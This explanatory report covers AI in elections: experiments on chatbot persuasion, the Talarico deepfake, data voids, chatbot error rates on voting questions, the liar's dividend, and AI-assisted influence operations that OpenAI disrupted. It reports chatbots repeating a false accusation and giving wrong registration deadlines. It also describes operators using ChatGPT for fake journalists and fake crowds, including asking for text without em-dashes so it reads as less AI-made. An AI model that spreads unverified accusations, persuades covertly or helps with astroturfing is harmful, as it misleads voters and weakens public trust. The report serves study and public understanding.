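In every country Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may simply have more information about some subjects than others.

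### Against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paired 4,055 people with one or the other for typed conversations about British policy, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

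The AI beat them by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and ordinary people by 8.2. The canvassers' median experience was about 10,000 conversations. Among participants who began by opposing the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

The researchers then invited 43 debaters back and let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have said in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

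When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. Its ordinary replies had run to 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, but their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much.

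This supports the idea that AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides, though the test changed length and speed together and can't separate their effects. It also raises a doubt about whether such a conversation counts as persuasion, since nobody can check 37 claims in about 14 minutes. People could still reject the conclusion, and most opponents did.

Limits on the length and speed of automated messages would remove much of the AI's advantage in a single conversation. But even the slowed AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a campaign can run a million copies of it at once. The comparison covers only text conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they may do better, and a friend's message may persuade more than either.

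### From opinions to actions

Elections depend on what people do, and agreeing with a chatbot is easier than acting on its advice. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to open a separate page and give their name and email address. Participants talked with an AI for about seven minutes. The researchers told the persuading models to hide their aim, and the control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic.

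Participants who talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They also gave more money to the organisations behind the petitions. In the debater study, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for professional canvassers.

In two petition experiments, chatbots that changed people's opinions more were not reliably better at getting them to sign. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the correlation between their effects on opinion and on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which was not significant. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting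 signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

The explanation seems to be that opinions and signatures change in different people. Someone who opposes nuclear disarmament can move a long way on an opinion scale and still not want to sign. Someone who already supports it has little room to move on the scale but may not have signed yet, and a chatbot can help them do so without changing their opinion. In the data, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and signing rose mainly among people who had. Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the United States, where the chatbots changed preferences mostly among opponents and raised supporters' stated chance of voting.

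The missing correlation deserves some caution, because the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 points in their effect on signing, and a correlation is hard to detect when one variable barely changes. Even so, studies that measure only opinions will miss chatbots that are good at getting sympathisers to act, and these may be more useful to a campaign than chatbots that change opinions. Voting is also harder than signing a petition already on the screen, because it happens days or weeks later and somewhere else.

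### How much lasts

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after a month in the United States. The debater study followed people for between five and ten months, and the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked with the AI or a canvasser about Save the Children gave no more than anyone else when they received a new bonus four and a half months later.

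A conversation in the last week of a campaign therefore affects the vote perhaps three times as much as one a month earlier. Repeated conversations might have a larger or more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Voters who don't have to listen

The main objection to all of these results is that voters can ignore a chatbot. Most of the experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2025 experiments completed seven exchanges on average, though only two were required, so the conversations seem to have interested them. But they had already set aside the time, unlike someone who gets a campaign's message while making dinner.

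Ben Tappin, a co-author of all three Hackenburg studies, argued in a 2025 paper that exposure matters more than persuasiveness in digital mass persuasion. The debater study accepts that the number of people who see a piece of online content varies far more than its effect on each of them. A campaign gains more by finding ten times as many people willing to talk to its chatbot than by doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness.

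*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much it costs to persuade a voter with a chatbot. In the first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees of state residents by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. The researchers then tried to recruit people outside the experiment. With advertisements on Meta's platforms, each conversation cost $3.68, including the cost of running the model. If 5 in 100 conversations change someone's mind, persuading one voter costs $74. Offering people a $1 reward lowered this to $53, and recruiting through Prolific lowered it to $48.

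The estimated cost of persuading one voter through conventional advertising is $100. This is based on a cost of about 5 cents per viewing of a video ad and the assumption that the ad has only 1% of the effect it had in the experiment, because viewers at home barely watch. The resulting effect is 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewings.

The comparison depends heavily on that assumption. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, whose median estimate was 14%, and the researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. That probably overstates the chatbot's cost, since someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot pays more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. Still, the estimates of $48 to $74 for the chatbot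 and $100 for advertising are weak evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

A "persuaded voter" here is also someone who changed their mind about college fees, not necessarily their vote. If a conversation changes 3 votes in 100, as in the American experiment, the Meta route costs $123 per vote. Newer models may lower the price. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, chatbots shifted opinion on the same immigration question by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost of each persuaded voter by about a third.

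Reaching enough people with a chatbot is a bigger problem than the price. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement with the $1 reward, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active users in the United States took part, around 5,500 voters would be persuaded. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots were not a substantially greater threat than existing methods of mass persuasion.

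Getting people's attention might become much easier. Hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A campaign can't insert its arguments into those conversations, but a chatbot's owner could.

Telling voters that they are talking to a machine may not make it less persuasive. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as AI. But DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and found that attacks on the model's political neutrality made it less persuasive. A chatbot that openly works for a party might be less persuasive for the same reason.

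### How many votes?

Suppose a campaign contacts one million people, 2% of them talk with its chatbot, and those conversations win 3 extra votes per 100 people. The campaign then gains 600 votes from 20,000 conversations. If all 600 voters would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the margin between the candidates changes by 1,200. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, but very few elections are that close.

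None of the three numbers is certain, so it helps to change them one at a time:

| Assumption changed | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| 10 million people contacted | 6,000 |
| 0.9% converse, as with the Meta advertisement | 270 |
| 10% converse | 3,000 |
| Effect of 1 point, about what remains after a month | 200 |
| Effect of 8 points, close to the Canadian result for Carney | 1,600 |

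The number of votes gained is the number of contacts multiplied by the share of people who converse and the effect of each conversation, so estimates vary widely. If 0.9% converse and the effect is 1 point, a million contacts yield 90 votes. If 10% converse and the effect is 8 points, 10 million contacts yield 80,000. The experiments have narrowed the effect of a conversation to between 1 and 10 points for most elections. They provide much less evidence about what share of contacted people would converse, which could be well under 1% for an unwanted text message and far higher for a chatbot that people already use.

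### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Political campaigns have begun using chatbots to try to change how people vote. Campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some use platforms that let volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters. AI can take the volunteers' place. The debater study cites 2026 reports that campaigns now use AI for such conversations, including a July NPR story and a case study by the company Convos on the Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Covert influence operations reportedly use AI this way too.

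Reports like these show that campaigns use chatbots, but not that chatbots win votes. People who answer a campaign's texts are more interested in politics than people who ignore them, and more likely to vote regardless of what the chatbot writes. Comparing the two groups would therefore make almost any chatbot look effective. A company describing its own product also has a reason to choose a successful example.

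None of the experiments described here followed a campaign's real voters to the polls. A field experiment could do that by randomly choosing which voters receive the AI's messages and then comparing everyone in the two groups, whether or not they replied. But if a million contacts produce 600 extra votes, the groups would differ by only 0.06 percentage points, and a simple comparison would need roughly ten million people in each group to detect that reliably.

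A better design would take voters who have already replied and randomly assign each one to a persuasive chatbot or to one that only gives practical information, such as polling hours. About 4,400 people in each group would then be enough to detect an effect of 3 percentage points. In the United States, researchers could check turnout against public records of who voted, but they would have to ask people whom they voted for.

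## What have fake videos and false chatbot answers done to elections?

Nobody has shown that an AI-made fake or a chatbot's mistake changed who won an election. But fakes are now a regular part of campaigns, and in October 2026 widely used AI tools repeated one as fact while Texans were already voting.

### The Talarico video

Suppose a candidate for office used to be a teacher. The day after early voting begins, someone posts an AI-generated video of a young man who says he is a former pupil and falsely accuses the candidate of a serious crime. The account uses a real former pupil's name, which makes the claim more believable, and some people may vote before the video is shown to be fake.

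A fact-checker telephoned the real man the next day. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reports that he said he was not the person in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He guessed that someone had taken pictures from his Facebook page. A detection tool rated the post's two clips 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. The fake wasn't especially good, since the lips did not fully match the words and the body stayed oddly still.

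The video spread anyway, reaching an audience of more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. X counts views, not people, so the real audience was probably smaller, and many viewers can't have been Texans. In a partisan newsletter piece, *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, Shalev (2026) wrote that 15 bots shared the video at once and that an account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. A week later copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares, according to the Associated Press story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026).

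Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other researchers attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work. This evidence is circumstantial, but several researchers reached the same conclusion. The Russian embassy did not respond to the Associated Press, and has previously denied interfering in American elections. A second video, apparently also from the group, used a former intern's name and photograph to attack Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. Two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees described a wider Russian campaign against candidates for Congress. Meduza's *deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports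 that this campaign had been running for weeks.

The AI Incident Database describes Storm-1516's standard method. The group posts a story from an invented whistleblower, accounts with no visible connection to the group spread it, and ordinary users and news sites then pass it on without knowing where it came from. In 2024 the group made almost the same accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, and the claims reached MSN, Microsoft's news site. In the Walz video, an actor impersonated a former student without using AI, though many people thought it was a deepfake. So AI replaced the actor in the group's existing method.

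The new element in 2026 was that AI tools repeated a false claim. The morning after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation. So did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, although the pages it cited didn't mention the accusation.

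Talarico won two weeks later, becoming the first Democrat Texas had elected to the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*).

### Data voids

A data void is a subject that people search for before reliable information about it exists. Search engines have had trouble with data voids for years, and chatbots now have the same problem. An LLM's training data ends months before anyone uses the model, so when someone asks about yesterday's news, the chatbot runs a web search and writes its answer from whatever it finds.

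A search on 21 October could have returned very little reliable material. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for Talarico's name with "former student" and "video", and found no matching reports from established outlets. Most online material about the accusation was probably the accusation itself. An experienced editor would treat the lack of coverage as a warning, because newspapers don't usually ignore a claim like this about a Senate candidate. But a model that summarises search results has only those results to work from, so its developers would have to train it to notice when expected coverage is missing.

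The wording of the question may also have contributed to the false answer. "Has anyone accused him?" seems to call for a yes or no, and a post making an accusation looks like grounds for a yes, but the correct answer was that someone had faked an accusation.

Chatbots do much better once reporters have established the facts. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June. Journalists had had about two months to establish what happened there, compared with less than a day for Talarico.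 In NewsGuard's January 2026 audit of 11 leading AI tools, the tools repeated false claims about controversial news more than 28% of the time.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them. She wants chatbots to tell users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, as many search engines do. A stricter rule would bar chatbots from repeating an accusation until an established outlet has reported it. That would have worked in this case, but it would also hold back true accusations that first surface on social media. A warning seems the better default, though some readers will ignore it.

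Brandt also argues that the chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. This is unproven, because NewsGuard's test showed what the chatbots answered, but not how many Texans asked, which only Google and Microsoft could know. The chatbots may well have given the claim more authority, since an answer from Google looks more official than a stranger's post.

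### Campaigns make their own fakes

In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, had already released a deepfake of Talarico under its own name. The 85-second online ad shows an AI-made Talarico speaking to the camera. IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* says he appears to read out and comment on old social media posts. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reports that the fake Talarico reads a line about "radicalised white men" and adds, "So true." Daniel Dale of CNN noted that the committee had never before shown a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long, and quoted an assessment of the video as hyper-realistic apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

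The ad carried an "AI GENERATED" label, which critics called easy to miss. Even a viewer who noticed it would have had trouble separating the old posts from the invented commentary, because the label marked the pictures as artificial without identifying the words the candidate never spoke. In June a conservative nonprofit released several more AI-made ads that distorted Talarico's words and positions, according to *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026).

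Nieman Lab (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads. The multiple is less informative than it looks, because it implies that spending in 2024 was only about $60,000. The total also includes harmless uses, such as an AI-made street scene in place of stock footage, so it does not measure spending on deception.

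By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 70% of them did not disclose the use of AI. That figure combines videos that would mislead viewers about a candidate, such as an AI-generated monologue, with ones that probably wouldn't, such as a street scene.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

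Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 is the case people cite most often as an election swung by AI. Two days before the vote, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both people said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before a vote, which made a rebuttal harder. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about 18% to 23%.

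The exit polls' error tells us nothing about the recording's effect. They had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, so Smer's win came as a surprise and the recording offered a ready explanation. But exit polls ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had swayed would already have been counted as a Smer voter. Smer won by nearly 148,000 votes, and about 74,000 of its voters would have had to choose Progressive Slovakia instead to close the gap. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the usual account neglects Slovakia's low trust in institutions and the role of its own politicians in spreading falsehoods. The recording could have cost Šimečka some votes, but nobody has measured how many.

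In January 2024, a fake Biden call reached between 5,000 and 25,000 phones in New Hampshire. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both the primary and the general election. Biden was not on the primary ballot but won easily through write-in votes. The call may have kept some people at home, but too few to change the result.

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She had been leading in the polls, and she won with 63% of the vote. A fake withdrawal suits the last few days of a campaign because it doesn't have to change anyone's opinion of the candidate, only convince supporters that there is no point in voting. But it is easy to refute, since the candidate can appear in public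 and deny it, while an accusation about something that happened in a classroom 14 years ago takes longer to disprove.

### Asking a chatbot about an election

When a chatbot gives a voter a wrong answer, it is usually because the software made a mistake on an ordinary question, not because a campaign targeted the voter.

Relatively few Americans ask chatbots about elections. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, mainly to learn about candidates and check facts (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Eight percent is still more than 20 million people. Many others get AI answers without going to a chatbot. In another Pew survey, 77% of adults said they come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans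 Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*).

Records of what people type into chatbots are a useful check on surveys. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections were political. People asked for facts, such as the election date, much more often than for advice on whom to choose. But when NPR asked five chatbots for advice before the midterms, four listed candidates to vote for.

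Estimates of how often the answers are wrong vary widely:

| Test | What counted as an error | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kevin Greene, Princeton, 2026 | Inaccurate on when, where and how to vote, or who may vote | 5–8% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

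Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. A question about polling hours has one correct answer, which an official website publishes, while a question about a candidate's record takes a longer answer with more chances for error. Forum AI's figure, from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), also counts an answer as wrong if it contains even one small error.

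Error rates also differed between chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of the October test, which covered seven products. About a third of the answers Anthropic's Claude gave to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have registered too late. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

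Errors that could mislead a voter in this way appeared in 5.9% of the answers. If each of the 20 million people in Pew's estimate asked one question about how to vote, more than a million would get such an answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, since most people weren't asking about logistics and many would have seen the right date elsewhere. A fair test would also compare chatbots with the sources those people would have used instead, such as friends and search engines, which also make mistakes.

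Random errors lose votes for both parties and largely cancel out in the result, but errors that fall on one group do not, so the accuracy gap between languages matters more than its size suggests. Greene's accuracy rates were consistently lower for questions in Spanish than in English or Chinese, and the language also affected whether Google showed an AI summary at all. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) also found a gap. ISD, the research institute that published the report, notes that de la Fuente has suggested a shortage of sources in Spanish as one cause. That would make the gap a milder version of the data void, though one that does not close after a few days.

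Chatbots' answers about elections seem to be improving. States United's *AI and Elections* reports better accuracy from ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, though their answers were still incomplete and inconsistent. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes a 2024 test in which 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones contained inaccuracies. Part of the improvement since then may come from a difference in scoring, because the 2024 test also counted a broken link as an inaccuracy.

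### The liar's dividend

After the fake accusation, Talarico's spokesperson blamed AI deepfakes and foreign bots. This was true, but a guilty candidate could have said the same about a real video. The opportunity to dismiss real evidence as fake is called the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit, though thousands of people had been there.

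In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by dismissing real scandals as misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than an apology or silence. It worked mainly when participants had read about the scandal, and had little effect when they had watched it on video.

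These results are only partly reassuring about video. The researchers ran the experiments before anyone could make a convincing fake video in a few minutes, and denials become more believable as fakes improve. Repeating the video experiments now would be one of the more useful things researchers could do. If denials have started to work against video, the public has lost a kind of evidence that helped hold politicians to account.

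Warnings about deepfakes can also help liars dismiss real videos as fake. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) found that warning people about deepfakes did not help them spot manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that any political video was fake, including real ones. A general message to "beware of deepfakes" may therefore do more harm than good, while correcting a specific fake doesn't have this problem.

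Ordinary viewers can't easily tell whether a video is AI-made by looking closely, and NewsGuard found that leading chatbots also fail to recognise AI-made videos. In the Talarico case, the best evidence came from a reporter who found the man supposedly shown in the video and asked him about it.

### Has AI decided an election?

Talarico, Biden and Connolly all won. Their wins are weak evidence that fakes are harmless, because a candidate can lose votes to a fake and still win, and covert groups may prefer to attack candidates who are already doing well. But they count against the idea that a well-timed deepfake can usually decide a race. Slovakia is the only one of the four cases where the target lost, and the argument that the fake changed the result there rests mostly on timing.

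Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the general case for scepticism in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue mainly that a shortage of falsehoods never limited misinformation. There was always more than anyone would read, and most people ignore it, so making it easier to produce changes little. The people who do seek it out tend to agree with it already. More convincing fakes add little either, since someone who wants to believe a fake will accept a crude one, and mislabelling an old photograph takes almost no effort. They also point out that political persuasion is difficult for everyone, and that voters' choices depend heavily on party loyalty and their own circumstances.

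Storm-1516 fits this argument well, since its 2024 video needed no AI and reportedly reached millions. The argument is weaker for chatbots. In the experiments, persuasive chatbots had larger effects than political advertising usually has, and search summaries reach people who weren't looking for propaganda. Simon and Altay could reply that someone still has to type the question, and that the answer is usually right in ordinary weeks.

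Another reply is that fake videos and false answers could do serious harm without changing any single result, if people slowly stop believing what they see or stop trusting that elections are fair. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. In a survey that Bode and Groome describe, election officials' main worries about AI were accuracy and the loss of public trust.

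The reply is plausible but needs better evidence. Lower trust in news on social media may be a sensible reaction to fakes rather than a harm. In the experiments on the liar's dividend, false denials did not lower people's trust in the media generally. Trust in the American news media had also been falling for decades before generative AI, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. It would be better to measure how often people accept genuine recordings, using new material every year. If that share fell while people got no better at rejecting fakes, it would suggest a harm that the sceptics have missed.

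Measuring the effect of one fake on one election is harder still. Suppose each of the 850,000 views of the Talarico video came from a different Texas voter, and the video persuaded 1 in 100 of them to switch from him to his opponent. He would have lost 8,500 votes and his opponent would have gained them, shrinking his margin by 17,000. In an election with about 8 million voters, that is about 0.2 percentage points. This change would be enough to decide a very close race, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people couldn't detect it because the poll's margin of error is about 3 points.

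Comparing Texans who voted on 19 October, and so could not have seen the video, with those who voted later would not isolate its effect. People who vote on the first day of early voting are usually committed partisans, and would differ from later voters even without the video. Platform records would allow a better comparison. X has records of which accounts saw the video, and researchers could survey those users and similar ones who happened to miss it. They would need the company's cooperation, and would have to start within days, before people forgot what they had seen and when they had made up their minds.

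## Can AI make a few people look like many?

People in democracies judge public opinion largely by counting. Journalists report how many people signed a petition, officials count the replies to a consultation, pollsters publish percentages, and social media users notice how many others liked a post. These counts are useful only if each response comes from a different real person. When a council receives 1,000 letters opposing a new road, it can conclude that at least 1,000 people cared enough to write, unless one resident sent them all.

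People faked public support long before AI, but writing 1,000 different letters took weeks, and copies of one letter were easy to recognise. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collected public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The data scientist Jeff Kao found that software had generated about 1.3 million of the comments in favour of repeal from one template by swapping in synonyms. For a few dollars, an LLM can write 1,000 letters that differ in tone, length and argument, and a search for repeated wording will probably miss them.

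A false count can also change people's opinions. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote as soon as they appeared. The first person to see such a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. Upvoting a comment is a much smaller step than changing a vote, so the experiment is better evidence that people notice numbers than that fake numbers can swing an election.

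### Fake crowds

Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. In February 2026, OpenAI described a clear case involving Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. ChatGPT users in several countries produced articles defending him, and others in the same network produced comments on those articles. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Some accounts complained about *Rolling Stone* Argentina's coverage of Rudnev under the magazine's posts about music.

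Most of these accounts got little attention from anyone outside the network. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions.

A network called Rybar did much better, and follower counts help to explain why. Rybar is a pro-Russian operation whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user linked to it asked ChatGPT for seven social media posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI's investigators later found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most successful post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827.

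Audience size explains most of that gap. The bigger account got about one view for every four followers, and the smaller one about one for every 15. At the same rate per follower, the bigger account would have got more than 700 times as many views. It actually got about 2,600 times as many, which leaves a factor of three or four for wording, timing and luck. Six posts aren't a controlled experiment, but better writing is unlikely to have made up for an audience 700 times smaller.

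On Telegram, investigators also found four Rybar-linked posts from one batch on four channels, and two of the posts quoted the other two. A reader would have seen what looked like people responding to each other, although one ChatGPT user had generated all of the text.

AI makes posts easy to produce, but it doesn't supply followers. Some operations appear to get followers by reusing existing pages and accounts. A Facebook page called Kenya Watchtower, which published a Russian operation's material, had previously been called Farmtown5. An X account named Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then stopped for about a decade. OpenAI considered this typical of hijacked and repurposed accounts, so many of those followers may never have chosen to read Focus Lens News.

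### Fake journalists and a front organisation

An operation without an audience can also reach one by getting its articles published by news outlets. "Dr Manuel Godsin" supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and his name appeared on 53 articles online, many of them on African news sites. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. The photograph used for him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian legal networking site. A ChatGPT user, probably working from Russia, had generated many of the articles and sometimes asked for text without em-dashes so that it would look less like AI.

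In October 2026 the company described a larger version of the same method in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Operators in Iran invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared under these names in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). One outlet had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also produced batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies.

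NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. One of the personas also appeared on Daily Kos, an American site, but in a section where anyone can post without an editor's review, so only the Middle East Monitor case shows that the writing got past an editor.

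The Russian operation in the same report went further and ran an organisation with real staff, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed head, Mia Clark, was an AI-made persona. The center hired people in Latin America to interview experts and write reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Most of what it published was therefore original work by real researchers. By contrast, the Burke Institute, the Russian front that mostly republished other people's articles, listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of it.

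The Russians used ChatGPT mainly for office work, including reports to their superiors, pay scales, and decisions about hiring and firing. They also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a clip released during protests in Bolivia in May. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. Another fake clip had the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians.

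For the operation's most successful hoax, the operators reported posing as a regional education authority in Peru and persuading schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Poles detest Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper confirmed one such event. A Polish site then reported it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

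The newspaper's confirmation matters because people who report to a boss have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI found that the same operators had taken credit for other events they did not cause.

These operations invented a few credible people rather than a crowd. NPR reports that campaigns placing stories in established media reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. This makes sense, because publication gives a story an audience and some authority that a thousand accounts without followers can't provide. But a few invented people can still make a view seem more widely held than it is. If a single office writes four articles under the names of apparently unconnected journalists, someone who reads the same argument in all four may reasonably take it more seriously.

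How much AI helped is less clear. OpenAI thought that both operations closely resembled complex ones from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher, agreed that the Russians had mostly saved effort, but he thought the Iranians had gained more, because a few years earlier an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

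### Rating the impact

OpenAI rates these operations on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo designed in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, before he joined OpenAI. The scale has six categories, and an operation moves up as its material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material spreads | Cases from 2026, as OpenAI rated them |
|---|---|---|
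| 1 | One community on one platform | |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with little pickup by real users | Focus Lens News (low 2) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low 3), Rybar (high 3) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Rudnev campaign and "Godsin" articles (both low 4), Iranian journalists (4) |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats or responds to it | Russian research centre's operators (5) |
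| 6 | A policy change or other concrete action, or a call for violence | |

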